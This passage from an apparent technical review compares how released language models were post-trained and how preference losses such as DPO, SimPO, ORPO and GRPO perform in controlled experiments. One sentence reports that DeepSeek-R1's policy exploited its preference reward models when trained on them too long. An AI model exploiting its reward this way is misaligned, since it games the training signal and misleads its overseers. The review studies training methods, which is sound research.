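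The paper's own example, a loss from Meta's Llama 2, needs a correction. The paper describes this loss as DPO with a shifted margin and predicts that, like DPO, it has no point at which training settles. But Meta used the loss to train a reward model, so the prediction applies to the reward model's scores. How those scores affect the policy also depends on the KL penalty.

### Four documented pipelines

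The surveys classify methods one at a time, while developers of released models use several in sequence. According to *WildTrace* (2026), a modern recipe typically involves SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Only some of the best-documented open releases follow this pattern.

Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, as described in their 2024 report. They began with SFT on about 940,000 prompts. For the preference stage, they collected responses from their SFT model and other models, and had GPT-4o rate each one for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They averaged each response's ratings and used the averages to form pairs of preferred and rejected responses, about 270,000 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

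That stage used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. This resembles SimPO's correction for length but keeps the reference policy. Dividing by length changes the implicit reward, so the derivation of DPO's ideal policy no longer applies. The final stage was PPO on about 30,000 maths and instruction-following prompts, with a reward only when a program confirmed that the answer was correct. Tülu 3.1, a later version of the smallest model, used GRPO instead of PPO.

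The same institute released Olmo 3 in 2025. Its reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, also went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but the developers built the DPO pairs without a judge. They took the preferred response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the larger model would usually answer better. For reinforcement learning, they started from GRPO and removed the KL penalty and the division by the standard deviation. They used programs to score answers in maths, code and instruction-following, and a language model to score general chat.

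DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 (2025) without a DPO stage. It first fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand long worked solutions, then used GRPO with rule-based rewards. It sampled answers from the resulting model and filtered them, keeping about 600,000. It then trained the original base model by SFT on these answers and 200,000 examples of other tasks. The final model therefore uses data from the first reinforcement-learning run but not its parameters.

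The researchers then ran a second round of GRPO. According to the version of the report published in *Nature*, they trained a reward model for helpfulness on response pairs judged by an earlier DeepSeek model, and a reward model for safety on single responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led the policy to exploit them.

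Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) followed a similar sequence for its two largest models: SFT on long solutions, GRPO on fewer than 4,000 problems, more SFT to combine long reasoning with quick answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The six smaller models learned from the larger ones. In on-policy distillation, the small model generates a response and is trained to match the large model's probabilities for each token. Alibaba compared this method with reinforcement learning, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint. Distillation scored 74.4% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, against 67.6% for reinforcement learning, and took about a tenth of the computing time.

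Distillation of this kind has continued to spread. NVIDIA trained the first Nemotron-Cascade, released in December 2025, with reinforcement learning one domain at a time, starting with RLHF, then instruction-following, maths, code and software engineering. The title of the 2026 report on its successor, Nemotron-Cascade 2, adds "multi-domain on-policy distillation" (cited in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, 2026).

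### Labelling the stages

The table below applies two of the schemes to three of these releases. One scheme starts from the objective and the other from the data.

| Stage | Raheja and Pochhi | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3: SFT | No place | No place |
| Tülu 3: DPO | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, offline | Own and other models' responses, AI judge, pair-wise |
| Tülu 3: PPO | No preference model, explicit KL, online | Own responses, program, point-wise |
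| Olmo 3 Think: SFT | No place | No place |
| Olmo 3 Think: DPO | Bradley-Terry, implicit KL, offline | Other models' responses, no judge, pair-wise |
| Olmo 3 Think: modified GRPO | No preference model, no KL, online | Own responses, programs and AI judge, group-wise |
| DeepSeek-R1: first SFT | No place | No place |
| DeepSeek-R1: first GRPO | No preference model, explicit KL, online | Own responses, program, group-wise |
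| DeepSeek-R1: second SFT | No place | Mostly an earlier checkpoint's responses, filtered, point-wise |
| DeepSeek-R1: second GRPO | Bradley-Terry for helpfulness only, explicit KL, online | Own responses, programs and reward models, group-wise |

Raheja and Pochhi label both DPO stages the same way, although Tülu 3's pairs are based on GPT-4o's judgments and Olmo 3's on which model was larger. Song's labels reflect that difference but not the change in Tülu 3's loss. Song also labels both DeepSeek's GRPO and Olmo 3's modified version as group-wise, although Olmo 3's version removes the standard deviation, which changes the objective.

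SFT has almost no place in either scheme because it involves no stated preferences, but it still affects what follows. GRPO learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, so the examples used in this first stage help determine which problems the later stages can use.

On-policy distillation fits the surveys' categories even less well. The small model writes its own responses, but there is no preferred response or reward model, and the feedback is a larger model's probabilities. It fits the KL-penalised objective easily, because minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}})$ is the same as solving that objective with a reward of zero and the larger model as the reference policy. The same formula therefore covers distillation and RLHF, even though the reference policy limits how far the model changes in RLHF and is the only thing the model learns from in distillation.

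### What "trained with DPO" leaves out

One method name is not enough to describe how Tülu 3 was trained. It can accurately be called a DPO model for its preference loss, an RLAIF model for its judge, or a PPO model for its last stage, so a comparison of "DPO models" with "PPO models" could include it in either group. "Qwen3 was trained with GRPO" is a worse description, because six of the eight Qwen3 models were trained mainly by distillation.

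A single name also hides how the stages interact. Suppose a developer trains a policy on one reward $r_1$, then uses the result as the reference policy for training on a second reward $r_2$. Applying the closed-form solution twice gives the ideal policy:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}\right)$$

The two rewards add up, so in theory the order of the stages doesn't matter. After DPO with $\beta = 1$, responses A, B and C from the earlier example have probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. If a program then gives A and B a reward of 1 for being correct and C a reward of 0 for being wrong, a second stage with $\beta = 1$ changes the probabilities to 27%, 44% and 29%. C keeps a substantial share because judges liked it.

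Without a KL penalty in the second stage, as in Olmo 3, an optimal policy never gives C, and every mixture of A and B is equally good. The preferences from the DPO stage don't affect which policies are optimal. They can affect the finished model only because training starts from the DPO policy and stops before their effect is erased. The finished model therefore depends on the order of the stages, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which appears in the objective or in either survey's labels.

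DeepSeek-R1 reports that the same reward model was useful for 400 steps but harmful over a longer run. A taxonomy that records the algorithm as GRPO and the feedback as a reward model would describe both runs identically.

### What closed laboratories disclose

The surveys make claims about closed models that go beyond the published evidence. Gao and colleagues write that ChatGPT and GPT-4 "are produced by the PPO method", and Raheja and Pochhi say that the three-stage RLHF pipeline underlies GPT-4, Claude and other frontier models.

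OpenAI said it used PPO for both of its models. The GPT-4 report (2023) also describes classifiers, built from GPT-4 itself, that gave the policy extra rewards during training for handling harmful requests correctly. By the surveys' distinctions, GPT-4 therefore learned from both human and AI feedback. OpenAI withheld the details of the data and the training method, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each kind of feedback contributed.

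Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits. It does not give the order of the stages, the losses or the amount of data, so an outsider could not fill in any row of the table above for Claude 4.

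## Experiments that change only the loss

Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 differ in their base models, data, judges and training stages as well as their losses, so the loss is only one possible reason for any difference in their behaviour. To find out what a loss contributes, researchers have to train the same model on the same data many times, changing only the loss. Two papers from 2026 report such experiments. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss separately and found a consistent gap between pairwise and pointwise losses. Li gave each loss one fixed setting and found almost no statistically significant differences.

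### Eight losses after the same SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT). ASFT, the simplest pointwise loss, uses the same odds-based score as ORPO. ORPO rewards a gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, whereas ASFT separately raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's score.

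ORPO and ASFT were designed to replace the SFT stage, so the researchers had to adapt both. They moved the imitation term into a separate SFT stage and used only the preference term afterwards. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. ORPO scored only 13.4% when they started from the SFT model but kept the imitation term, so a separate SFT stage was not enough by itself.

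Multiplying the scores in ORPO and ASFT by a tuned β, which neither method originally had, added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on the same benchmark. On a summarisation task with a 3-billion-parameter model, it added 43.4 points for ASFT. Anyone who had compared the original ASFT with a tuned DPO on that task would have attributed the gap to the loss, when it came mostly from the missing β.

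All eight losses therefore have a β, but its value varies among them. The researchers tried at least six values for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported the best result. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best β ranged from 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO to 1 for SimPO.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
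|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

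The summaries column gives the percentage of 500 comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference summary. The margin of error is about 2.5 points, so only ASFT clearly differs from the others. AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard use general instructions, with a language model as the judge. The maths column gives average accuracy on six benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

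On both 8B benchmarks, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The same was true on Mistral 7B and on maths with the 14B Qwen model. To test the pattern, Gorbatovski and colleagues considered all 70 ways of splitting eight methods into two groups of four. If the pairwise and pointwise labels made no difference, each split would be equally likely to have the largest gap between groups. The actual split had the largest gap on all four 8B measures they tested, so p = 1/70 (0.014) for each, the smallest value this test can produce. The four results are not independent, since they come from the same eight models. On the 3B model trained on general instructions, two measures also gave 0.014 and two did not reach significance.

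The gap does not seem to depend on a single setting. When the researchers averaged the three best settings for each loss on the 8B model, the worst pairwise loss scored 25.7% and the best pointwise loss scored 22.8%. But DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tested, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest. The true best settings for these five losses may lie outside the tested range, so a wider search could shrink or widen the gap.

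Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters most, and that the choice of score is secondary. The comparison of ORPO with ASFT supports this, because the two share a score but differ by about 7 points on AlpacaEval 2. However, their extra experiments include a counterexample, the forward-KL score from f-DPO, which Wang and colleagues had already found to perform poorly. On the 14B model, replacing DPO's score with this one lowered maths accuracy from 32.8% to 28.4%, below every pointwise loss in the table. Switching the forward-KL loss from pairwise to pointwise lowered accuracy by only another 0.9 points. The choice of score is therefore secondary among the scores the eight losses use, but a bad enough score can matter more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise.

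### Bias towards particular prompts

Their explanation for the gap starts from the fact that a model's scores can be high or low across all replies to a prompt. Suppose both recorded replies to the nervous user have high scores, 3 for the winner and 2 for the loser. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between them, which is 1. With β already included in the scores, the loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal weights of 0.27, so the two pushes sum to zero.

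ASFT's loss pushes the winner up with a weight of 0.05 and the loser down with a weight of 0.88. The model could follow most of this push by lowering both scores together, which would not improve the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that the pushes from every pairwise loss sum to zero for each prompt, while those from a pointwise loss generally do not. They argue that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to remove these prompt-wide biases, leaving less for learning which response is better.

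If this is right, the gap should appear only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for both jobs on an easy task and too little to remove much bias on a very hard one. The researchers built a toy version with 2,000 artificial comparisons and a network of one to eight hidden units. Without prompt bias in the data, all the losses were equally accurate. When they added a bias to half the prompts, pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with about three hidden units, but the gap closed in networks with more than four.

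The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work. Its relevance to language models is less certain, because the researchers classified summarisation as easy and the 3B instruction task as hard based partly on the results they wanted to explain. They also measured the share of variation in trained models' scores that came from differences between prompts. On the 8B model, this share was higher after pairwise training, as their account predicts, but the 3B results were mixed. A stronger test would be to predict, before training any models, which new tasks will show a gap.

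### Twenty DPO variants on school maths

Li ran about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems with 1,319 in its test set. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems. The project took about 235 GPU-hours (10 GPU-days), far less than the 651 GPU-days Gorbatovski and colleagues used, largely because Li did not tune each variant.

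In the main comparison of losses, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO came first with 53.9% and SimPO last with 38.2%. Li tested each variant against DPO and, since some would probably beat it by chance, divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 19 to get 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO at that threshold, including ORPO, whose lead of 4.1 points had a p-value of 0.013. SimPO was significantly worse.

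This is a weaker result than it sounds, because five seeds can detect only large differences. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point or 0.8 standard deviations, meaning that it would find such a difference four times out of five. A standard power calculation for two groups of five gives very different figures:

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
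| Difference detected 80% of the time, in standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| The same difference in points, with DPO's spread | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Chance of detecting 0.8 standard deviations | About 20% | About 2% |

Li would have needed about 50 seeds per variant to reach the stated power at the corrected threshold. Given how much DPO and ORPO varied between seeds, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass. The experiment gives good evidence that no variant beats DPO by 10 points in this setting, but little evidence about leads of 1 to 4 points, the size of many gains that papers report.

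Li discovered after the main runs that the training software had ignored the seed when ordering the data. For 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss value. Yet the published results give every variant a nonzero spread in accuracy, which is hard to explain if training was identical. If the spread comes from something other than training, the p-values do not measure how reliably one loss function outperforms another.

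Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters with three seeds each. Their order stayed the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, a change larger than ORPO's lead over DPO. In these corrected runs, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, and IPO's worst seed scored higher than DPO's best. A t-test on the six scores gives a p-value of about 0.01, which would not pass the threshold for 19 comparisons either, but makes it harder to conclude that the variants all perform equally well.

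### SimPO's move from last to first

In Li's most striking result, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5B and the best at 7B. For 1.5B, the table shows the scores after the seed fix. For 7B, it shows two scores, one for each GSM8K scoring rule. The strict rule counts an answer only if it is in the required format, and the flexible rule looks for a number in the response.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
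|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7B, and DPO comes first. The flexible rule can pick the wrong number from a correct answer, and it must have done so often for SimPO, whose flexible score is lower than its strict one. Still, the reversal depends on which rule is used. Li acknowledges that format contributes to it and suggests that training without a reference policy helps a model learn the format. At 1.5B the two rules agree to within 1.4 points, so format does not explain why SimPO did badly there.

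SimPO's hyperparameters are a more likely explanation for the 1.5B result. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a γ-to-β ratio of 5, and describes the variants' settings as published defaults. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, however, the SimPO paper recommends a ratio of 0.5. SimPO's scores are averages per token, so the ratio sets how far the winner's average log-probability must exceed the loser's to meet the target. At a ratio of 0.5, the winner's tokens must be about 1.6 times as probable as the loser's on average, compared with about 148 times at a ratio of 5.

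Few pairs can meet that target, so training keeps updating the model on pairs it already ranks correctly. The low β also makes SimPO weight all pairs almost equally. A pair gets a weight of 0.65 if the winner's average log-probability is 1 lower than the loser's, and 0.60 if it is 1 higher. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.27.

The same β suited DPO better. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods on maths with Qwen2.5 7B, DPO did best at β = 0.1, the value Li used, while SimPO did best at β = 20, the highest value they tried. After tuning, SimPO trailed DPO by about 1.3 points instead of 11.5. They used base models and a different dataset, so the best settings for Li's models could be different, but tuning probably explains much of the gap in the 20-variant comparison.

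*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that these methods are sensitive to their settings. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with several settings and tested it on MT-Bench. DPO worked relatively well at β = 0.01 but much worse at the other values, and sometimes scored lower than the SFT model it started from. The training curves looked similar, so a developer watching them would not have noticed the difference. Liao and colleagues were promoting a method that needs less tuning, so they had a reason to stress this problem.

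A change in training method also complicates the 7B result. In the main comparison, Li trained all the parameters of the smaller models but used LoRA at 7B, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also used it at 3B, where it changed the scores by less than 2 points. But 3B is an odd size for this test because the strict scores there mostly measure format. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one, and SFT, DPO and SimPO all lowered its flexible score. Without a 7B run that trains all the parameters, the effects of size and LoRA can't be separated.

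### How much the loss matters outside DPO's family

Li ranks the factors by effect: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the type of training, 9 for online versus offline, and 1 for the loss. The figure for the loss is too low even for the variants in the same paper. After the seed fix, DPO, IPO and KTO differed by up to 3.2 points at 1.5B, and the full set of 20 variants spanned 15.7 points.

The three versions of GRPO differed even more. All of them sampled four answers per question and had no KL penalty. SGRPO, which works token by token, scored 58.0% at 1.5B, the best result of any method at that size. GSPO, which works on whole responses, scored 39.6%, and CISPO, which clips the weights differently, scored 5.2%. The untrained model scored 31.2%, so training with CISPO left the model almost unable to answer in the required form.

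These figures exaggerate the effect of the loss, because the GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints saved after one of three passes through the data. CISPO's runs also clipped 73–85% of the updates and produced invalid KL divergence values, which suggests a numerical failure. At 0.5B, where the checkpoints do not differ in this way, SGRPO still beat GSPO by 12.6 points. A survey that groups all three under "GRPO" would hide a choice that mattered more here than the choice between DPO and IPO.

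The differences nearly vanished on other tasks. The models trained on GSM8K at 1.5B differed by 19.3 points on that benchmark but by 0.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, they averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, while the untrained model averaged 59.3%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training task. A simpler reading is that training barely changed the models' general reasoning, so there were no differences for these tests to detect.

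### Opal's classes against the scores

Li's table also provides a check on the equivalence classes from Gaikwad's Opal procedure. If the classes capture what matters in practice, methods in the same class should score alike when everything else is equal. The comparison below includes only methods that clearly match between the two papers. It leaves out APO, for example, because Gaikwad and Li seem to use the acronym for different methods.

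| Method | Opal's verdict | GSM8K, 1.5B | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | DPO's class | 49.8% | |
| cDPO | DPO's class | 50.7% | +1.0 |
| SPPO | DPO's class | 52.6% | +2.8 |
| ORPO | Same class as SimPO | 53.9% | +4.1 |
| SimPO | Same class as ORPO | 38.2% | −11.5 |
| IPO | A different class | 52.4% | +2.6 |
| CPO | A class of its own | 51.4% | +1.7 |
| KTO | Not reducible | 50.5% | +0.7 |

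A method's class in Opal does not predict its score here. DPO, SPPO and cDPO (a version of DPO that allows for wrong labels) are in the same class and score within three points of one another. But KTO, which Opal puts in a different class, scores closer to DPO than SPPO or cDPO does, and CPO and IPO also score closer to DPO than SPPO does. SPPO's result is also hard to interpret because its training loss rose to 84 during these runs, a sign that optimisation had gone wrong, although the model still scored well.

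The other class fails more visibly, since it contains both the worst of all 20 variants, SimPO, and the best, ORPO. This gap undermines the advice to choose between equivalent methods by ease of implementation, but it does not contradict Gaikwad's theorem, which does not cover the scores of trained models.

SimPO's setting and ORPO's imitation term, which Li kept, are two causes of the gap that are unrelated to the score that Opal compares. SFT alone scored 54.4% at 1.5B, so imitation could account for most of ORPO's 53.9%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed this term and tuned both methods, SimPO and ORPO scored within 1.4 points of each other in all four columns of their results above. That agreement fits Gaikwad's class, but DPO and IPO, which Opal puts elsewhere, scored about as close to them.

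### RainbowPO: combining the variants

Frameworks can also help researchers design new losses. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) breaks down ten methods and identifies seven components that at least one of them adds to DPO or changes in it: length normalisation, the shape of the loss, a fixed margin, the reference policy, a weight that varies with the context, selective sampling of responses, and an SFT term. It then tests each component by adding it to DPO.

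Their most interesting step concerns SimPO's margin $\gamma$. Adding such a margin to DPO made it worse, although SimPO needs one. Like Han and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues treated SimPO's margin as a stand-in for the missing reference policy, and they combined it with the real one. Let $a$ again be a response's average log-probability per token, and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same average under the reference policy. The combined margin is

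$$\beta\big[a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[a_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y_w)-a_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y_l)\big]-(1-\alpha)\gamma$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives SimPO, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the length-normalised DPO that the Allen Institute used for Tülu 3. Values in between give new losses that are hard to see until the two methods are written as one formula.

They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on pairs of its own responses, which a reward model had ranked, and added components one at a time. The scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

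| Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% |
| With length normalisation | 44.3% |
| With the mixed reference as well | 47.5% |
| With a different learning-rate warm-up as well | 48.5% |
| With contextual weights as well (RainbowPO) | 51.7% |

One of these steps changes the optimiser's schedule, not the loss. Among the components left out, IPO's squared loss lowered DPO's score by 2.4 points, and adding an SFT term to length-normalised DPO lowered its score by 4.4 points.

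The components also interacted in ways the formula did not predict. The mixed reference raised length-normalised DPO's score by 3.2 points but lowered plain DPO's by 1.7. Selective sampling helped plain DPO slightly but hurt the length-normalised version. Zhao and colleagues describe the components as mathematically orthogonal but not empirically independent.

RainbowPO also describes all of its components as necessary, but its evidence for the mixed reference is weak. Removing the mixed reference from the finished method lowered the score by only 1.1 points when GPT-4 was the judge, and raised it by 0.7 points when Llama 3 70B was.

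After one pass through the data, RainbowPO scored 48.1% and SimPO 48.0%. After three passes, RainbowPO scored 51.7%, against 48.4% for tuned SimPO and 43.7% for a tuned DPO. RainbowPO's advantage may therefore be that it keeps improving with more training, which could be valuable when preference data is scarce. The researchers could not explain this continued improvement. They also used AlpacaEval 2 scores to choose the components, so the final score on that benchmark is probably somewhat inflated, and they tested only one base model.

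In their one-pass comparison, SimPO beat ORPO by 25 points, whereas Li found ORPO ahead and Gorbatovski and colleagues found the two nearly equal. ORPO scored 22.91%, compared with 22.92% for the model before training, so ORPO training apparently had no effect. This seems more likely to reflect an unsuitable setting than a property of odds ratios.

### DiscoPOP: searching for a loss

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to design new losses. Starting from Tang and colleagues' GPO, in which a method is a function $f$ of DPO's scaled margin, they showed GPT-4 several known losses with their scores and asked it to write the code for a new one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss, measured it on MT-Bench, reported the score to GPT-4, and asked for another loss. They tested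 about 100 losses this way.

The one they named DiscoPOP blends two familiar losses, DPO's logistic loss and the exponential loss. With $z$ as the scaled margin,

$$f(z) = \big(1-\sigma(z/\tau)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/\tau)\,e^{-z}, \qquad \tau = 0.05$$

The logistic part of the DiscoPOP loss dominates when the policy prefers the losing response, and the exponential part dominates when it prefers the winning one. The loss breaks both conditions that Tang and colleagues set for $f$, because it is not convex and it slopes upwards at zero, where training starts. Its value is 0.85 at $z = 0$ but 0.79 at $z = -0.12$, so the first updates should make the policy prefer the losing response. Lu and colleagues noticed the odd gradient at zero and suggested that the extra randomness might help.

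It can also do harm. In a test where the model was supposed to write positive film reviews, it wrote mostly negative ones after training with β = 0.01, and Lu and colleagues suspected that it was stuck in the dip to the left of zero. At β of 2.5 or more, training collapsed. The search gave GPT-4 results only for β = 0.05, so it could not have penalised a loss for failing at other values.

The gains were modest:

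| Measure | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.89 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| The same, corrected for length | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Summaries, win rate against human-preferred ones | 88.3% | 87.6% |
| The same, corrected for length | 82.8% | 81.9% |

On AlpacaEval 2, Lu and colleagues also tested a public model that other developers had trained with DPO from the same starting point. Its length-corrected score was 14.7%, almost the same as DiscoPOP's, so it differed from Lu and colleagues' own DPO model by about as much as DiscoPOP did.

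A loss's score in the search was also a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score, 7.98, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Lu and colleagues picked DiscoPOP from the shortlist because it did well across the later tests, so those tests were no longer an independent check on it.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches for a loss by adjusting the parameters of a family of loss functions, rather than by asking a language model for code. It runs the search on MuJoCo, a set of simulated movement tasks, and then transfers the result to language models, so the loss is not chosen by its score on the final benchmark.

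Neither RainbowPO nor DiscoPOP is among the eight losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned or Li's 20 variants, but the tuned comparison is relevant to some of RainbowPO's components. Zhao and colleagues rejected IPO's squared loss because it did worse than DPO's, whereas in the tuned 8B comparison IPO scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on the same benchmark. SimPO's lead over DPO was 10 points in Zhao and colleagues' one-pass comparison and 4.8 points after they tuned both methods and trained for longer. It was 0.8 points in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which started from a different version of Llama.

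## Experiments that change where responses and judgements come from

Gorbatovski et al. and Li kept the responses and the judge fixed and changed the loss. Other researchers have kept a loss such as DPO or IPO fixed and changed the source of the responses or of the judgements about which response is better. These changes often affect scores more than switching between two tuned losses does.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

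The best-known early comparisons were between PPO and DPO. Switching from one to the other changes the loss, the source of the responses and usually the need for a reward model all at once.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with PPO on dialogue and programming in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They also tested iterated DPO, in which the policy writes new responses, a reward model or a set of test cases labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs.

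| Task | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless dialogue, reward score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory programming problems | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition programming | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On helpful and harmless dialogue, fresh samples explain much of PPO's lead over DPO. Iterating DPO closed 63% of the gap in reward score, although when GPT-4 compared responses directly, PPO's lead shrank only from 12 points to 8. On SafeRLHF, iterated DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

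Data preparation also mattered. Plain DPO on SafeRLHF gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. The same loss reached the 95.8% in the table after the researchers fine-tuned the model on safe responses and removed pairs whose two responses had the same safety label.

For programming, the DPO model was trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs supplied with the CodeContests benchmark. After one pass through them, it wrote meaningless fragments of code. Iterated DPO also scored lower than the SFT model, even though test cases identify correct programs almost perfectly.

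In Xu and colleagues' experiments, PPO's success depended on tuning. The first version scored 18.0% on the introductory APPS problems, far below iterated DPO. They would have reported that DPO was better if they had stopped there. Normalising the advantages raised PPO's score to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, matched the data more closely. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tülu 2, with both methods on the same preference pairs from each of five datasets, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average. It scored about 3 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

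PPO's average safety gain of 2.3 points over DPO comes from a single dataset, the 2023 votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. Training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's average safety score was slightly lower than DPO's.

The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice between PPO and DPO. When DPO was used on all 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, size and judge, so the range has no single cause.

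The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DPO as simpler and often strong, but says that carefully tuned online PPO can beat it on harder preference data. These two comparisons can't show whether that advantage comes from PPO's loss or from its fresh samples.

### The same loss on old and fresh responses

Li's 8.9-point gap between GRPO and DPO has the same problem, because GRPO ran online and DPO offline. To separate the effect of the loss from the effect of where the responses come from, researchers have to run the same loss on both online and offline responses.

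Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training using IPO. Tang and Guo also led the paper that introduced GPO. They treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and used it to relabel four datasets. The offline policies trained on the relabelled pairs. The online policies trained on their own responses, which were compared by a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs. Both kinds of training therefore had the same information about the true judge.

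Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, and generally a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, possibly because it covers more responses. To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and used them as an offline dataset. This barely helped, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the offline policy came much closer to the online one. Pairs generated by the final online policy, which should have been of higher quality, didn't help much either.

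Replaying the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. Heavy shuffling made the results worse, but light shuffling did not. A pair's value therefore depends on when the policy trains on it, and is greatest when the pair compares responses that the policy is currently likely to give. The coverage proof for RLHF and DPO does not capture this effect because it is based on which responses the data contains, regardless of their order.

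These policies had only 770 million parameters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and added GRPO. Its offline DPO run also trained on the model's own responses, but only those written before training began. The other DPO runs refreshed the response-writing model after every step or every few steps. A program judged the maths answers, and a reward model judged the responses to general instructions.

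| Method | Responses refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
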